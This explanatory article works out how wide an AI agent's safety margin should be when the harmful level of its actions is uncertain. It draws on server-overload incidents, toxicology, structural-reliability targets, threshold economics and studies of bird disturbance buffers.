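# How Wide an AI Agent's Safety Margin Should Be When the Harmful Level Is Uncertain

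## Acting when the harmful level is unknown

A safety margin is the gap between the estimated level at which an action starts to do harm and the highest level that a rule permits. Doctors leave one when they choose the first dose of a new drug for a human volunteer, as do wildlife agencies when they decide how close a boat may come to a nesting colony. Like them, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on their own) need margins because they often have to act before anyone has measured the harmful level.

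Suppose an agent has to collect a large set of records from an online service that thousands of people share. The more requests the agent sends per second, the sooner it finishes, but at some rate the service becomes overloaded and stops working for everyone. The agent doesn't know that rate, and the people who run the service may not know it either.

Operators of large services, such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code, regularly face this problem. In an April update, GitHub (2026) named the rapid growth of agent-driven programming as the main reason its load was rising. The company had begun expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February it was designing for thirty times its current scale. In its August availability report, GitHub (2026) described a burst of incoming events that saturated a shared database already running near its limit. Queries slowed, and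 automated jobs queued or failed to start, in an incident that lasted two hours and fifty minutes. GitHub did not blame agents for the burst, but agent traffic could saturate a database in the same way.

### The basic terms

The *action level* is how much of an action the agent takes. In the example, it is the number of requests the agent sends per second. The *harm threshold* is the action level, or exposure, above which harm occurs. Suppose engineers estimate the threshold at 1,000 requests per second and cap the agent at 700. The *safety margin* is then 300 requests per second. Because this margin is measured from an estimate, it may not protect the service if the estimate is too high. If the service actually fails at 650 requests per second, the agent can bring it down while staying within its cap.

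*Exposure*, which toxicologists also call dose, is how much of the harmful thing reaches whatever needs protection. For the shared service, it is the load on the servers. This differs from the agent's action level because other people's traffic adds to it and some requests are much heavier than others. A cap on the action level therefore controls exposure only when the link between the two is stable. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases in which the public's use of AI strained courts, benefit offices and other public services. They distinguish a rise in the number of submissions from a rise in the complexity of each one, and point out that a rate limit is unlikely to help with the second. For example, a court that accepts the same number of claims as last year has more work if each claim is three times as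 long.

The *dose-response function* gives the probability of a harmful response at each level of exposure. For the service, it might show almost no chance of failure at half load, a small chance at 80 percent and near certainty at 110 percent. The curve depends on the choice of *endpoint*, which is the measured effect that counts as harm. Choosing a response time above two seconds as the endpoint, instead of a complete outage, would make the harm threshold much lower.

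Regulators face the same choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* defines the critical effect as the adverse effect, or precursor to one, that appears at the lowest dose. The agency assumes that preventing this effect prevents the others too. Often the endpoint is a stand-in for something harder to measure. For example, IUPAC's chemistry glossary entry *measurement endpoint* lists the number of fledglings per nest each year as a measure related to the reproductive success of bald eagles. A stand-in can stay steady while the thing people care about declines, or the reverse.

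### From an exposure limit to a distance

Nobody can measure every bird's or whale's exposure, so wildlife rules often regulate distance instead. Noise and drifting spray weaken as they travel, so a limit on exposure implies a minimum distance. A *buffer* is a safety margin expressed as a distance.

The intensity of noise from a small machine in the open falls with the square of distance. If exposure is 100 units at one metre, it is 100/*d*² at *d* metres. If the estimated harm threshold is 4 units, exposure reaches it at √(100/4) = 5 metres. A cautious regulator who permits only 1 unit, a quarter of the estimated threshold, has to keep the machine √(100/1) = 10 metres away. The fourfold margin in exposure therefore doubles the distance and quadruples the area closed off around the machine.

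The width of a buffer depends heavily on how fast exposure falls with distance. If exposure followed 100/*d* instead, the same two limits would lie at 25 and 100 metres, and the stricter one would close sixteen times as much ground. Every buffer therefore relies on estimates of both the harm threshold and the decline in exposure with distance, and an error in either puts the line in the wrong place. Distance doesn't apply to the shared service, so a cap on requests protects it as a buffer protects a bird.

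### Variability and ignorance

A harm threshold can be uncertain because of *variability*, which is real difference between individuals or situations, or because of *ignorance*, which comes from missing data or a wrong model. EPA calls ignorance "uncertainty." EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) distinguishes the two by noting that more research can reduce ignorance but can only help assessors describe variability better.

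EPA's *Uncertainty and Variability* uses body weight as an example. An assessor who estimates people's weights by eye can remove some of the uncertainty by weighing them on a scale, but their weights will still differ from person to person.

The load the shared service can take is uncertain for two reasons. Nobody may have tested it, which is ignorance that a test would reduce. The limit also changes from hour to hour. On August 6, GitHub replaced some of its servers in a routine deployment, which briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic shifted to the remaining sites and pushed them past their limit. A test the day before would have been accurate for that day but would have overstated the capacity available during the deployment.

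Ignorance and variability need different remedies. When most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, it is often sensible to start with a wide margin and narrow it after more measurement. Measurement helps less with variability, because thresholds that differ widely will still differ widely once they are known. One response to variability is to protect the most sensitive individuals. EPA defines a population's threshold as the lowest threshold of any individual in it, and says that regulators generally try to keep exposure below that level. Another response is to split the population and give each part its own limit, for example one request rate for working hours and another for the night.

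An average is a poor guide in either case. If ten servers fail at rates between 600 and 1,400 requests per second, with an average of 1,000, a cap of 900 on each server is 10 percent below the average but still lets traffic overload every server whose threshold is below 900. Ignorance also makes variability harder to handle, because a small sample may well miss the most sensitive individuals.

### Sharp thresholds and rising risk

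Some systems tolerate more and more of an action and then fail all at once. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, gives the example of a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests per second. At 11,000 its servers begin to crash, and each crash moves more load onto the servers that remain. Reducing traffic to 9,000 almost certainly does not stop the crashes, because only a fraction of the servers are still working. If that fraction is a tenth, traffic has to drop to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover. An agent that raised traffic 10 percent above the healthy level could therefore take down far more than 10 percent of the service, and it could not repair the damage by returning to its previous rate.

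Risk can also climb gradually, with no single request rate at which harm begins. Programs that call a service usually wait a fixed time for an answer, then give up. As load rises, answers slow down and a growing share arrive too late. AWS's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* explains that half of all requests fail once the median response time equals the waiting time.

Toxicologists make a similar distinction. For chemicals that seem to have a threshold, the EPA looks for a dose below which it expects no harmful effect. For many carcinogens, it assumes there is no threshold and draws a straight line from the lowest reliable data point down to zero dose and zero response. Risk is then exposure multiplied by the slope of the line, so halving the exposure halves the risk, and any exposure above zero carries some risk. A wide enough margin can bring the risk close to zero if there is a sharp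 threshold, but if risk rises steadily with exposure, somebody has to decide what probability of harm is acceptable, which can't be settled by data alone.

Ignorance and variability are easy to confuse because both can turn a sharp threshold into a gradual curve. If a service has one exact breaking point, equally likely to lie anywhere between 800 and 1,200 requests per second, then a rate of 900 has a 25 percent chance of breaking it, and the chance rises steadily with the rate. A load test would find the breaking point and turn that slope back into a step. A population of individuals with different sharp thresholds also produces a gradual curve, because more of them respond as the level rises, but this slope would remain even if every threshold were known. The two situations can therefore call for different actions even when their curves are identical.

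### Limits learned from data

Engineers can write a cap such as 700 requests per second by hand. For an agent that takes many kinds of action in many circumstances, they may instead use a *learned safety constraint*, which limits the agent's actions based on a harm estimate learned from data.

One approach starts from records of past behaviour. For the shared service, each record might hold one minute's request rate, the time of day, the existing load and what happened next. Developers label each record harmful or harmless according to the endpoint, for example whether more than one request in a hundred failed. They then train an estimator, a statistical model that predicts the probability of harm from the circumstances of a proposed action. Many of the training methods come from reinforcement learning. Someone sets a limit on that probability, and when the agent runs, the software allows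 proposed actions that fall below the limit and blocks or replaces the rest.

Setting a limit by the estimated chance of trouble can still leave a margin, though a less visible one. Suppose people would accept a 5 percent chance of trouble if they fully trusted the estimator, and it gives 5 percent at 1,000 requests per second and 2 percent at 800. Setting the limit at 2 percent leaves a margin of 200 requests per second. How well this margin protects the service depends on the estimator's quality near the limit, where it usually has the least data because a well-run service has very few outages. For this reason, Google puts load testing first among its precautions and advises engineers to push components until they break.

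A common measure of success is the *violation rate*, the share of actions or episodes (complete runs of a task) in which the agent breaks the safety limit. This rate can be misleading when the limit is learned, because an agent can stay below the limit in every episode and still cause outages if the estimated limit is too high.

The estimator may also be right for the conditions in which people gathered the data but wrong for those in which they use the limit. This difference in conditions is called *distribution shift*. Google warns that artificial test traffic may not reveal the limits that real traffic does. EPA's guidance on ecological effects makes a comparable point about laboratory animals, which cannot look for other food as wild ones can. Conditions can also change over time. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits (saved changes to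 code) grew from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August. It also reports that the outage, which lasted nearly eight hours, began when traffic reached a new peak and one component failed to scale with it. An estimator trained on April's logs would have had no examples of the service under August's load.

When a limit blocks the agent's preferred action, what it does instead is its *fallback action*. It might stop, wait, send requests more slowly or ask a person. A fallback deserves the same scrutiny as the action it replaces. Retrying a moment later, an obvious fallback, can make an overload worse. In one of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. The sender retries those a second later on top of the normal 10,100, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The excess keeps growing until the server may crash.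 Such retries added traffic during GitHub's recovery on August 17. Google recommends waiting for longer, randomly varied intervals and capping the number of attempts. Fallback code is also seldom run, and Google cautions that code engineers seldom run often doesn't work.

### Too narrow and too wide

A margin that is too narrow fails to prevent harm. During the August 26 incident, GitHub's engineers throttled incoming traffic to relieve the database, but they first set the throttles slightly too high to protect it fully. They then had to restore the service slowly and by hand.

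If the margin is too wide, the agent finishes late or not at all while the service has capacity to spare. Google notes that simple rate limits tend to leave capacity unused. In one of its examples, each cluster of servers breaks at 5,000 requests per second and demand peaks at 19,000. Four clusters can carry that load, but the operator needs six to be able to lose any two, which means 50% more hardware. In public services, protective measures can also harm people who had no part in the problem. Schmitz and colleagues find that the measures governments can deploy fastest against a surge, such as fees, often make access less equal.

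An outage caused by too narrow a margin produces complaints and an incident report. Too wide a margin causes a small loss every ordinary day, and nobody investigates whether the extra width was needed. This difference can bias the people who set limits towards wide margins, while an agent rewarded only for finishing its task is biased towards narrow ones. Reducing one error increases the other unless better knowledge of the harmful level makes it possible to reduce both. Given the loss from each error and a probability for each possible harmful level, one can calculate the best limit.

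Ecologists, fisheries managers and drug regulators have worked for decades on how to limit an action when the harmful level is uncertain. The same problem arises when an oil company wants to drill near a breeding ground, a farmer wants to spray close to a neighbour's crop, or a navy wants to use its sonar. In each case, more of the action brings more benefit, but the harmful level varies and somebody has to set a limit before the evidence is complete.

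Servers and wildlife differ in ways that affect which lessons transfer. A server usually recovers. *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) reports that the bots that overload library websites do no permanent damage and that service returns to normal once they move on. A bird population that has abandoned its breeding ground may not come back. An agent can also learn from its last request within seconds, while a biologist may wait years to see whether a buffer worked. But biologists have since returned to some of the sites and counted the animals, so there is evidence on whether the buffers were wide enough.

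## Calculating a margin from costs and uncertainty

The best rate for the agent that collects records from a shared service depends on how bad an outage would be and how likely each possible harm threshold is.

Let *x* be the agent's rate in units of ten requests per second, so that the engineers' estimate of 1,000 becomes 100. Each unit of rate is worth *b*. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the service fails at a cost of *H*. The engineers describe what they know about the threshold with a normal distribution (the bell curve) that has a mean of 100. Its standard deviation, *s*, measures how unsure they are, since a normal distribution puts about two-thirds of the probability within *s* of the mean. The agent should choose the rate that maximises

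*bx* − *H* × (probability that the threshold lies below *x*)

One more unit of rate always adds *b* to the benefit. It also raises the chance of failure by roughly the height of the bell curve at *x*, so the expected cost goes up by *H* times that height. Going faster pays until the two are equal:

*b* = *H*/(*s*√(2π)) × exp(−(100 − *x*)²/(2*s*²))

Solving for the safety margin, 100 − *x*, gives

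margin = *s* × √(2 ln(*H*/(*b s* √(2π))))

The equation has a second solution at the same distance above the mean, but that is the worst rate to choose. Above it the bell curve falls, so extra speed adds little further risk. An outage costs *H* however far the agent overshoots, so at some high enough rate the gain from speed would outweigh even a certain outage. The calculation therefore needs a maximum rate, here 120.

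The table gives the margins for *b* = 1, with the chance of an outage at each.

| Standard deviation *s* | Margin, *H* = 100 | Chance of outage | Margin, *H* = 1,000 | Chance of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 4.8% | 27 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 24 | 12% | 49 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 23 | 23% | 68 | 1.1% |
| 35 | 18 | 30% | 77 | 1.4% |

As the engineers become less sure of the harmful level, the margin widens steadily if an outage costs 1,000. If an outage costs 100, the margin widens at first and then shrinks, even though the chance of an outage keeps rising.

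### Why more uncertainty can narrow the margin

A margin is worthwhile only if slowing down makes an outage noticeably less likely. With *s* = 10, slowing by one unit near the mean cuts the chance of an outage by about 4 percentage points. At *H* = 100 that reduction is worth 4, and the agent gives up only 1. With *s* = 40 the threshold could lie anywhere in a much wider range, so the same step cuts the chance by just under 1 point, which is worth slightly less than the 1 the agent gives up.

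Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) gives an example in which a manager keeps a variable at 0.49 instead of 0.51. If the manager knows that the threshold is 0.50, this prevents harm that would otherwise be certain. If the threshold is uncertain, it reduces the probability of a bad outcome by only 4 percent.

In the formula, the margin is largest when *s* is about 0.24 × *H*/*b*, where it equals exactly one standard deviation and the chance of an outage is 16 percent. For *H* = 100, the peak comes at *s* = 24. At about *s* = 39, the best rate jumps from roughly 90 to the maximum of 120, and the margin disappears. For *H* = 1,000, the peak would come at *s* = 242, but the margin reaches 100 at about *s* = 49, and the agent sends nothing.

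At *s* = 39, an agent in the first situation can expect a net benefit of at most about 50 without more information, compared with about 93 if it knew the threshold exactly. A load test that found the threshold would therefore be worth up to about 42 units, so the agent should not simply run at full speed. The formula leaves out this gain because it allows for only one decision.

The shrinking margin also depends on the formula's assumption that the agent's work keeps its benefit when the service fails. If the outage destroys that benefit too, the margins for *H* = 100 become about 20, 32, 39 and 42, and they are still widening at *s* = 35. So greater uncertainty justifies a narrower margin only when the harm is limited and modest compared with the benefit of the action.

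Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found a similar rise and fall in a model of a polluted ecosystem, using numbers from earlier work on lakes. A manager decides how much phosphorus may enter a lake each period. Some of it carries over to the next period, and above a threshold the lake starts to recycle phosphorus, which makes the pollution worse. Crossing the threshold is reversible. They define precaution as how far below the usual target the manager keeps the expected level of pollution.

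If the manager is certain that the lake is just below the threshold, extra precaution brings no benefit. Some uncertainty makes it worthwhile, but when uncertainty is very high, a costly reduction barely changes the chance of crossing, so less precaution is worthwhile again. Brozović and Schlenker get this result both for random swings in the lake (variability) and for the manager's ignorance of where the threshold lies.

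Better information can therefore justify more precaution for one person and less for another. In one example from an earlier version of *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), two groups agree that the threshold probably lies 0.2 above the target, but the first group's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the second group's has a standard deviation of 0.1. Research that reduced the uncertainty would justify more precaution from the first group and less from the second. The 2011 paper suggests that this helps explain why some regulators want immediate cuts in pollution until the science improves while others want to wait, even when both sides have the same goals and use the same model.

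Earlier economists had concluded that uncertainty about a threshold always calls for more care. The disagreement is partly about what "more uncertainty" means. Brozović and Schlenker point out that in those earlier models it meant a higher hazard rate, the chance that the threshold lies just ahead given that the agent has not already crossed it. Spreading out a bell curve of possible thresholds instead raises the hazard rate far below the mean but lowers it near the mean, so an agent already working close to the mean has less reason to step back.

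### Thresholds that only a crossing can reveal

An agent that has run at 600 requests per second without trouble has information that the original bell curve did not include. If crossing the threshold causes harm immediately and the threshold doesn't change, every rate up to 600 is safe. Tsur and Zemel (1994) built a model on this observation in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*. In their model, an aquifer becomes useless if the water table falls below an unknown level and salt water enters. This can happen only when the water drops below its lowest level on record.

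If the manager of an aquifer knows its critical level, the best plan leads to the same water level from any starting point, but if the critical level is unknown, the best plan for a range of starting levels is to keep the water where it is. Within that range, pumping faster than rain refills the aquifer would be worthwhile if the manager knew the critical level, but the expected loss from reaching it by accident is too large. The right limit therefore depends on history, and two managers with identical aquifers may be right to hold them at different levels.

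Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, studied how someone in this position should explore. A harmless step shows that the new level is safe, but not how close the threshold is. If crossing the threshold destroys the resource regardless of the size of the overshoot, reaching a given level in several small steps carries the same total risk as one large step but delays the benefits. The best plan is therefore to experiment at most once.

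Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2,000 requests per second, crossing it ends the service permanently, and the agent values each period's output at 95 percent of the previous period's. Under Diekert's equations, the higher the rate the agent already knows is safe, the less risk it should take to learn whether it can go higher. From 600, it should make a single jump to about 1,037, with a 31 percent chance of destroying the service. From 1,000, it should go only to 1,026, and from any rate above that it should stay where it is.

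That 31 percent comes from a model in which the only loss is the agent's own future output, but the other users of the service would lose too. Diekert also studied several users who share one resource and decide separately. Each keeps the gain from its own extra use while everyone bears the risk, so in most cases they experiment too aggressively. But if the level they know to be safe is valuable enough, each does best by staying there as long as the others do.

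Gradual testing makes more sense when the damage grows with the overshoot, or when someone can repair it. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a pollutant that does not accumulate and whose damage a manager can reverse at a cost. The shared service is similar, since requests don't pile up from one day to the next if the service keeps up, and engineers can restart a server. The best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times before the manager stops testing. As repairs become more expensive, the amount of experimentation can rise over one range of costs and fall over another.

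All of this assumes that harm appears promptly. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) considers a threshold that, once crossed, causes a catastrophe only after a random delay, as may happen with the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Without a delay, the planner stops where the gain from going slightly further equals the hazard rate multiplied by the damage, which is the shared-service rule adjusted for the levels already tried. With a delay, the planner must also consider whether an earlier step has already triggered the catastrophe.

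If lowering the level now would reduce the eventual damage, a planner who suspects it has already crossed the harmful level should cut back, and may raise the level again once enough time has passed without harm. If cutting back would do little to reduce the damage, the planner should take the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism. This rule follows from their assumptions, but it would be dangerous for an agent that underestimated how much harm it could still prevent.

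Delay also weakens the evidence from a clean record. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two histories with the same total of past actions. The absence of harm so far is good evidence that the total is still below the threshold if most of the increase happened long ago, but almost no evidence if the increase is recent. For an agent, an hour without complaints at a new rate is weak evidence that the rate is safe if queues take a day to fill.

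When an error cannot be repaired, an agent may do best not to experiment at all. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, models an agent that can either follow a policy that works in familiar situations or abstain. His algorithm lets the agent learn by acting only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, roughly when the situation is not too unfamiliar. Otherwise the agent abstains and gives up whatever it might have learned or achieved.

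### Fixing an allowed probability of harm

Many rules set a maximum probability of harm without putting a value on the harm, or use a low percentile of an estimate, as US law does for marine mammals. For the shared service, operators might accept a 5 percent chance that the cap is above the threshold. If the threshold follows a normal distribution, the cap has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. With *s* = 10, the margin is 16 and the cap is about 840 requests per second.

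If the engineers know only the threshold's mean and standard deviation, they can use Cantelli's inequality. For every distribution, the chance that the threshold lies *k* or more standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/(1 + *k*²). Setting this bound to 5 percent gives *k* = √19, or about 4.36, which lowers the cap to about 560 requests per second.

| Allowed probability | Multiplier, normal distribution | Multiplier, only mean and variance known |
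|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |

Not knowing the distribution's shape requires an extra margin, which grows quickly as the allowed probability falls. At 1 percent and *s* = 10, the Cantelli margin is 99.5, so the agent can hardly act.

The larger multiplier is sometimes necessary. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) gives a distribution with only two possible values that reaches the limit exactly. For the shared service with *s* = 10, the threshold is about 1,023 requests per second on nineteen days out of twenty and 564 on the other. A service that loses nearly half its capacity during occasional maintenance would look much like this. Engineers who fitted a bell curve to its mean and variance would set a cap of 840 and have an outage on every maintenance day.

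*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same bound in reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns from rewards and costs. Any policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the original limit on the probability of excessive cost, but the method rejects some policies that meet only the original limit.

A fixed limit on the probability of harm still implies a cost of harm. With *b* = 1, a 5 percent limit gives the same margin as the cost calculation when *H* is about 97 at *s* = 10, and when *H* is about 339 at *s* = 35. The rule therefore treats the same outage as three and a half times as costly just because the engineers know less about the threshold. If an outage really costs 1,000 and *s* is 10, the rule's margin is too small, at 16 instead of the 27 given by the cost calculation.

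Structural engineers adjust for this. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes guidance on how reliable buildings should be, based its targets on cost-benefit analysis. JCSS's *Target Reliability* allows an annual failure probability of about 1 in 1,000 where the consequences are minor and safety is expensive, and about 1 in a million where the consequences are large and safety is cheap. For the most common case, the target is 1 in 100,000. When loads or strengths vary by more than 40 percent of their mean, as in many earthquake designs, *Target Reliability* recommends a less demanding target because high reliability would cost too much. When they vary by less than 10 percent, it recommends a stricter one. Engineers who design against earthquakes therefore accept a higher chance of failure when they are less certain, as the agent does in the table.

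### How much data a limit needs

Both methods so far use a mean and a standard deviation, which must be estimated. The fewer the observations, the larger the multiplier must be to cover errors in the estimates. For a normal distribution and a 5 percent chance that the next threshold falls below the cap, the multiplier is 1.645 if the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, 1.78 if they are estimated from 19 tests, and 2.34 if from five.

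Another method doesn't assume that breaking points follow a bell curve. Suppose engineers have found the breaking points of 19 comparable services and want to set a cap for a twentieth. If nothing distinguishes the new service from the others, each of the twenty is equally likely to have the lowest breaking point. The new service therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking below the lowest of the 19, so a cap at that lowest value gives 95 percent protection. For 99 percent protection, the engineers need 99 earlier services.

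This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 19 that the engineers might have drawn. If they happen to draw only sturdy services, the lowest value will be too high. The engineers need 59 observations instead of 19 to be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of all such services lie below the lowest observed value.

An agent usually can't find the level that causes harm without causing some, so its records more often cover harmless actions. If the true chance of harm were 1 percent per trial, the probability of 299 harmless trials in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. An unbroken run of 299 harmless trials is therefore the fewest that can support a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. If one trial causes harm, the same claim requires 473 trials in total. Claiming a rate below 0.1 percent requires 2,995 trials, all harmless. When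 no trial has caused harm, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence.

The trials have to be independent and free of distribution shift. If an agent sends 299 requests in one quiet minute, they all share the same conditions, so they don't count as 299 independent trials and may not predict what happens at busier times. The result also applies only to the rates the agent tried. Clean trials at 600 requests per second can support a limit of 600, but they don't show how much higher the rate could safely go.

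### If nobody can price the harm

Any margin implies a value of *H*, even where choosing one may seem absurd, as for a human life or the last colony of a species. With *s* = 20 and *b* = 1, the engineers' cap of 700 requests per second is the best choice only if *H* for an outage is about 154. If the operators think the true figure is nearer 1,000, their cap is too high, and they can see this without agreeing on an exact value. JCSS describes a similar approach for human lives, in which engineers calculate the cost per life saved and keep it comparable with that of similar systems.

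A rough estimate of *H* is often enough, because *H* enters the formula through a logarithm and then a square root. At *s* = 10, a tenfold increase in *H* from 100 to 1,000 widens the margin from 17 to 27. A rough estimate is much less adequate when the threshold is poorly known. At *s* = 35, the same increase widens the margin from 18 to 77, which is the difference between working at nearly full speed and hardly working. The people setting the limit then have to settle on a value for *H* or reduce the uncertainty. For the worst cases, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis instead of a standard target, and accepts that the conclusion may be not to build.

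### If the tail is a guess

A safe limit usually lies far below the mean, where there is little or no data, so its position depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. To test how much this matters, we can replace the normal distribution with one that has the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, such as Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. At *s* = 10 and *H* = 1,000, the best margin hardly changes, from 27 to 26, although the chance of an outage at that margin triples to about 1 percent. At *H* = 10,000, the margin grows from 35 to 49. The shape of the tail therefore matters most when the harm is severe, which is also when a margin is most important.

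Cantelli's inequality doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but it still needs the correct mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026), on the control of machines under random disturbances, adds a second term to the margin for errors in those two numbers. For a single threshold and a 5 percent limit, the extra term is 4.47 times the largest combined error that the engineers consider possible in the mean and standard deviation. If that error is 2 units, the term adds about 9 to the margin, on top of the 44 that Cantelli's inequality requires when *s* = 10.

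Economists have also modelled people who dislike acting on probabilities they don't trust. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) shows that this dislike affects climate policy through both the policy's effect on the chance of crossing a threshold and the difference between the policy's effects before and after the crossing. Someone still has to decide how strong the dislike should be, much as someone has to choose *H*.

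More data can replace the guess for moderate probabilities, but not for very small ones. To directly confirm JCSS's usual target of 1 failure in 100,000 per year, engineers would need to watch about 300,000 comparable structures for a year without a failure. They rely on a model of the tail instead. JCSS warns that its targets do not cover failures caused by human error or ignorance. It handles gross errors separately, through supervision of design and construction.

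## Distances that keep people from disturbing birds

Weston, McLeod and colleagues (2012), in *A review of flight initiation distances and their application to managing disturbance*, describe the standard way to measure how close a person can come to a bird before disturbing it. An observer walks towards a bird at a slow, steady pace and notes how far away they are when it stops what it is doing to watch them (the *alert distance*) and when it flees by flying, running, swimming or diving (the *flight distance*). The observer repeats this with many birds and takes a high percentile of the distances as the buffer.

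A longer distance is more cautious because the harm comes from being too close. If a buffer equals the 95th percentile of flight distances, about 5 percent of the birds would flee before a person reached the edge of the buffer.

*AvianBuffer* (Guay, van Dongen and colleagues, 2016) presents an online tool that calculates such buffers from 9,190 flight distances for 251 Australian species. The tool adds 1.645 standard deviations to the mean, the same multiplier that gives a 5 percent chance of harm under a normal distribution. Flight distances don't follow a normal distribution, but for species with few measurements the formula usually gives a wider buffer than the raw percentile does, and Guay and colleagues preferred to err toward wider buffers. When they drew small random samples from the nine species with more than 150 measurements each, samples of fewer than about 20 tended to underestimate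 the 95th percentile. A buffer calculated from the raw distances of a handful of birds is therefore likely to be too narrow.

Blumstein (2003) reported in *Flight-Initiation Distance in Birds Is Dependent on Intruder Starting Distance* that birds generally flee at a greater distance if the person starts walking toward them from farther away. Weston and colleagues warn that if the observer starts too close, the measurement may include only the least sensitive birds.

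### Alertness and flight as endpoints

If a bird becomes alert, it does so before or as it flees, so a buffer based on alert distance is at least as wide as one based on flight distance. It also protects feeding time that birds would otherwise lose watching people. Whitfield and Rae (2014) note in *Human disturbance of breeding Wood Sandpipers Tringa glareola* that conservationists consider alert distance the best basis for a buffer because it gives animals time to adapt their response.

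Alertness is much harder to observe than flight. Guay, McLeod and colleagues (2013), in *Observer effects occur when estimating alert but not flight-initiation distances*, tested this under nearly ideal conditions, with black swans that graze on short grass beside a lake in central Melbourne. One experienced observer and four newly trained ones each approached the swans 40 to 50 times, using laser rangefinders. On average, the swans became alert at 28 metres and fled at 14. The five observers agreed on flight distances, but the novices recorded longer alert distances than the expert. Flight distance ranged from 30 to 60 percent of alert distance, depending on who measured.

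Swans on land are alert about 8 percent of the time anyway, so an observer can mistake ordinary watchfulness for a response to being approached. With smaller birds, observers often see no alertness. An experienced observer recorded an alert distance in only 24 percent of 753 approaches to shorebirds.

### Estimating an alert distance for Latham's snipe

Latham's snipe is a wading bird that weighs about 150 grams, breeds in Japan and spends the rest of the year mostly in Australia, where it hides by day in thick vegetation. Many of its wetlands are in towns, so planners need to know how far away to keep people. *Estimating setback distances for a threatened, cryptic, data-sparse migratory shorebird* (Hansen, Honan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,529 flight distances from 20 sites but only eight alert distances, all from an earlier study.

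The flight distances came from surveys in which observers walked slowly through a wetland, paused often and judged by eye how far away each snipe took off. The 95th percentile was 50 metres. To turn flight distances into alert distances, Hansen and colleagues made two estimates of how alert distance rises with flight distance. A line fitted to the eight snipe had a slope of 1.1. Lines fitted to data from eight related shorebirds, including the bar-tailed godwit and the eastern curlew, had a slope of 1.4.

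For a snipe that flees at 50 metres, the first slope gives an alert distance of about 55 metres and the second about 70. Whitfield and Rae found some support in wood sandpipers for a rule of thumb that alert distance is double flight distance, which would give 100 metres.

Hansen and colleagues then estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing data. They drew 10,000 samples, grouping the records by site and observer, and calculated alert distances from them. The table gives the results in metres. Estimate 1 uses the eight snipe. Estimates 2a and 2b use the related species, 2a with the raw 95th percentile of flight distance and 2b with the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations.

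| Confidence level | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2a | Estimate 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 44.6 | 56.1 | 61.6 |
| 80% | 59.8 | 75.7 | 80.6 |
| 90% | 72.8 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| 95% | 84.7 | 108.0 | 94.9 |

They set Estimate 1 aside because the 95th percentile of flight distance among the eight snipe was only 26 metres, so the line would have to extend far beyond its data. They used the other two estimates to recommend a minimum buffer of 75 to 110 metres, depending on how much risk the planner accepts.

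Hansen and colleagues write that these widths would prevent 80 to 95 percent of alert responses. But those percentages are the table's confidence levels, which describe how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, not the share of birds that would stay calm. As a rough check, 95 percent of the recorded flights began within 50 metres, and the borrowed slope converts a flight distance of 50 metres to an alert distance of about 70. If that slope holds for snipe, a 75-metre buffer might prevent well over 80 percent of alert responses. If snipe hidden in long grass notice people much earlier than godwits on open mud do, even 110 metres may be too little. Nobody has yet tested the buffers in the field.

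The data also varied widely with the site and the observer. Estimate 2a's median was 13 metres at one tidal marsh and 108 at another. A single observer or team recorded all the flights at the first marsh, as at nine of the 20 sites, so the birds there may have been unusually bold or the observer may have underestimated distances. The observers at the Melbourne lake, who had rangefinders, agreed on flight distance. Rangefinders would therefore reduce the ignorance in the snipe data, but not the variability between marshes.

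### Whether a distance belongs to the species or the place

Managers who take a buffer from published flight distances assume that a species behaves much the same everywhere. *Testing a key assumption of wildlife buffer zones* (Blumstein, Anthony and colleagues, 2003) reports a test of this assumption at Botany Bay, near Sydney. The researchers approached eight species of shorebird 726 times at six sites, which ranged from the edge of an oil refinery to a reserve closed to the public. Both species and site affected flight distance, but species mattered about three times as much. Masked lapwings fled early and silver gulls late wherever they were, and the differences between species did not change significantly from site to site. The researchers concluded that managers can start from a species' published distance and check it with a short local survey.

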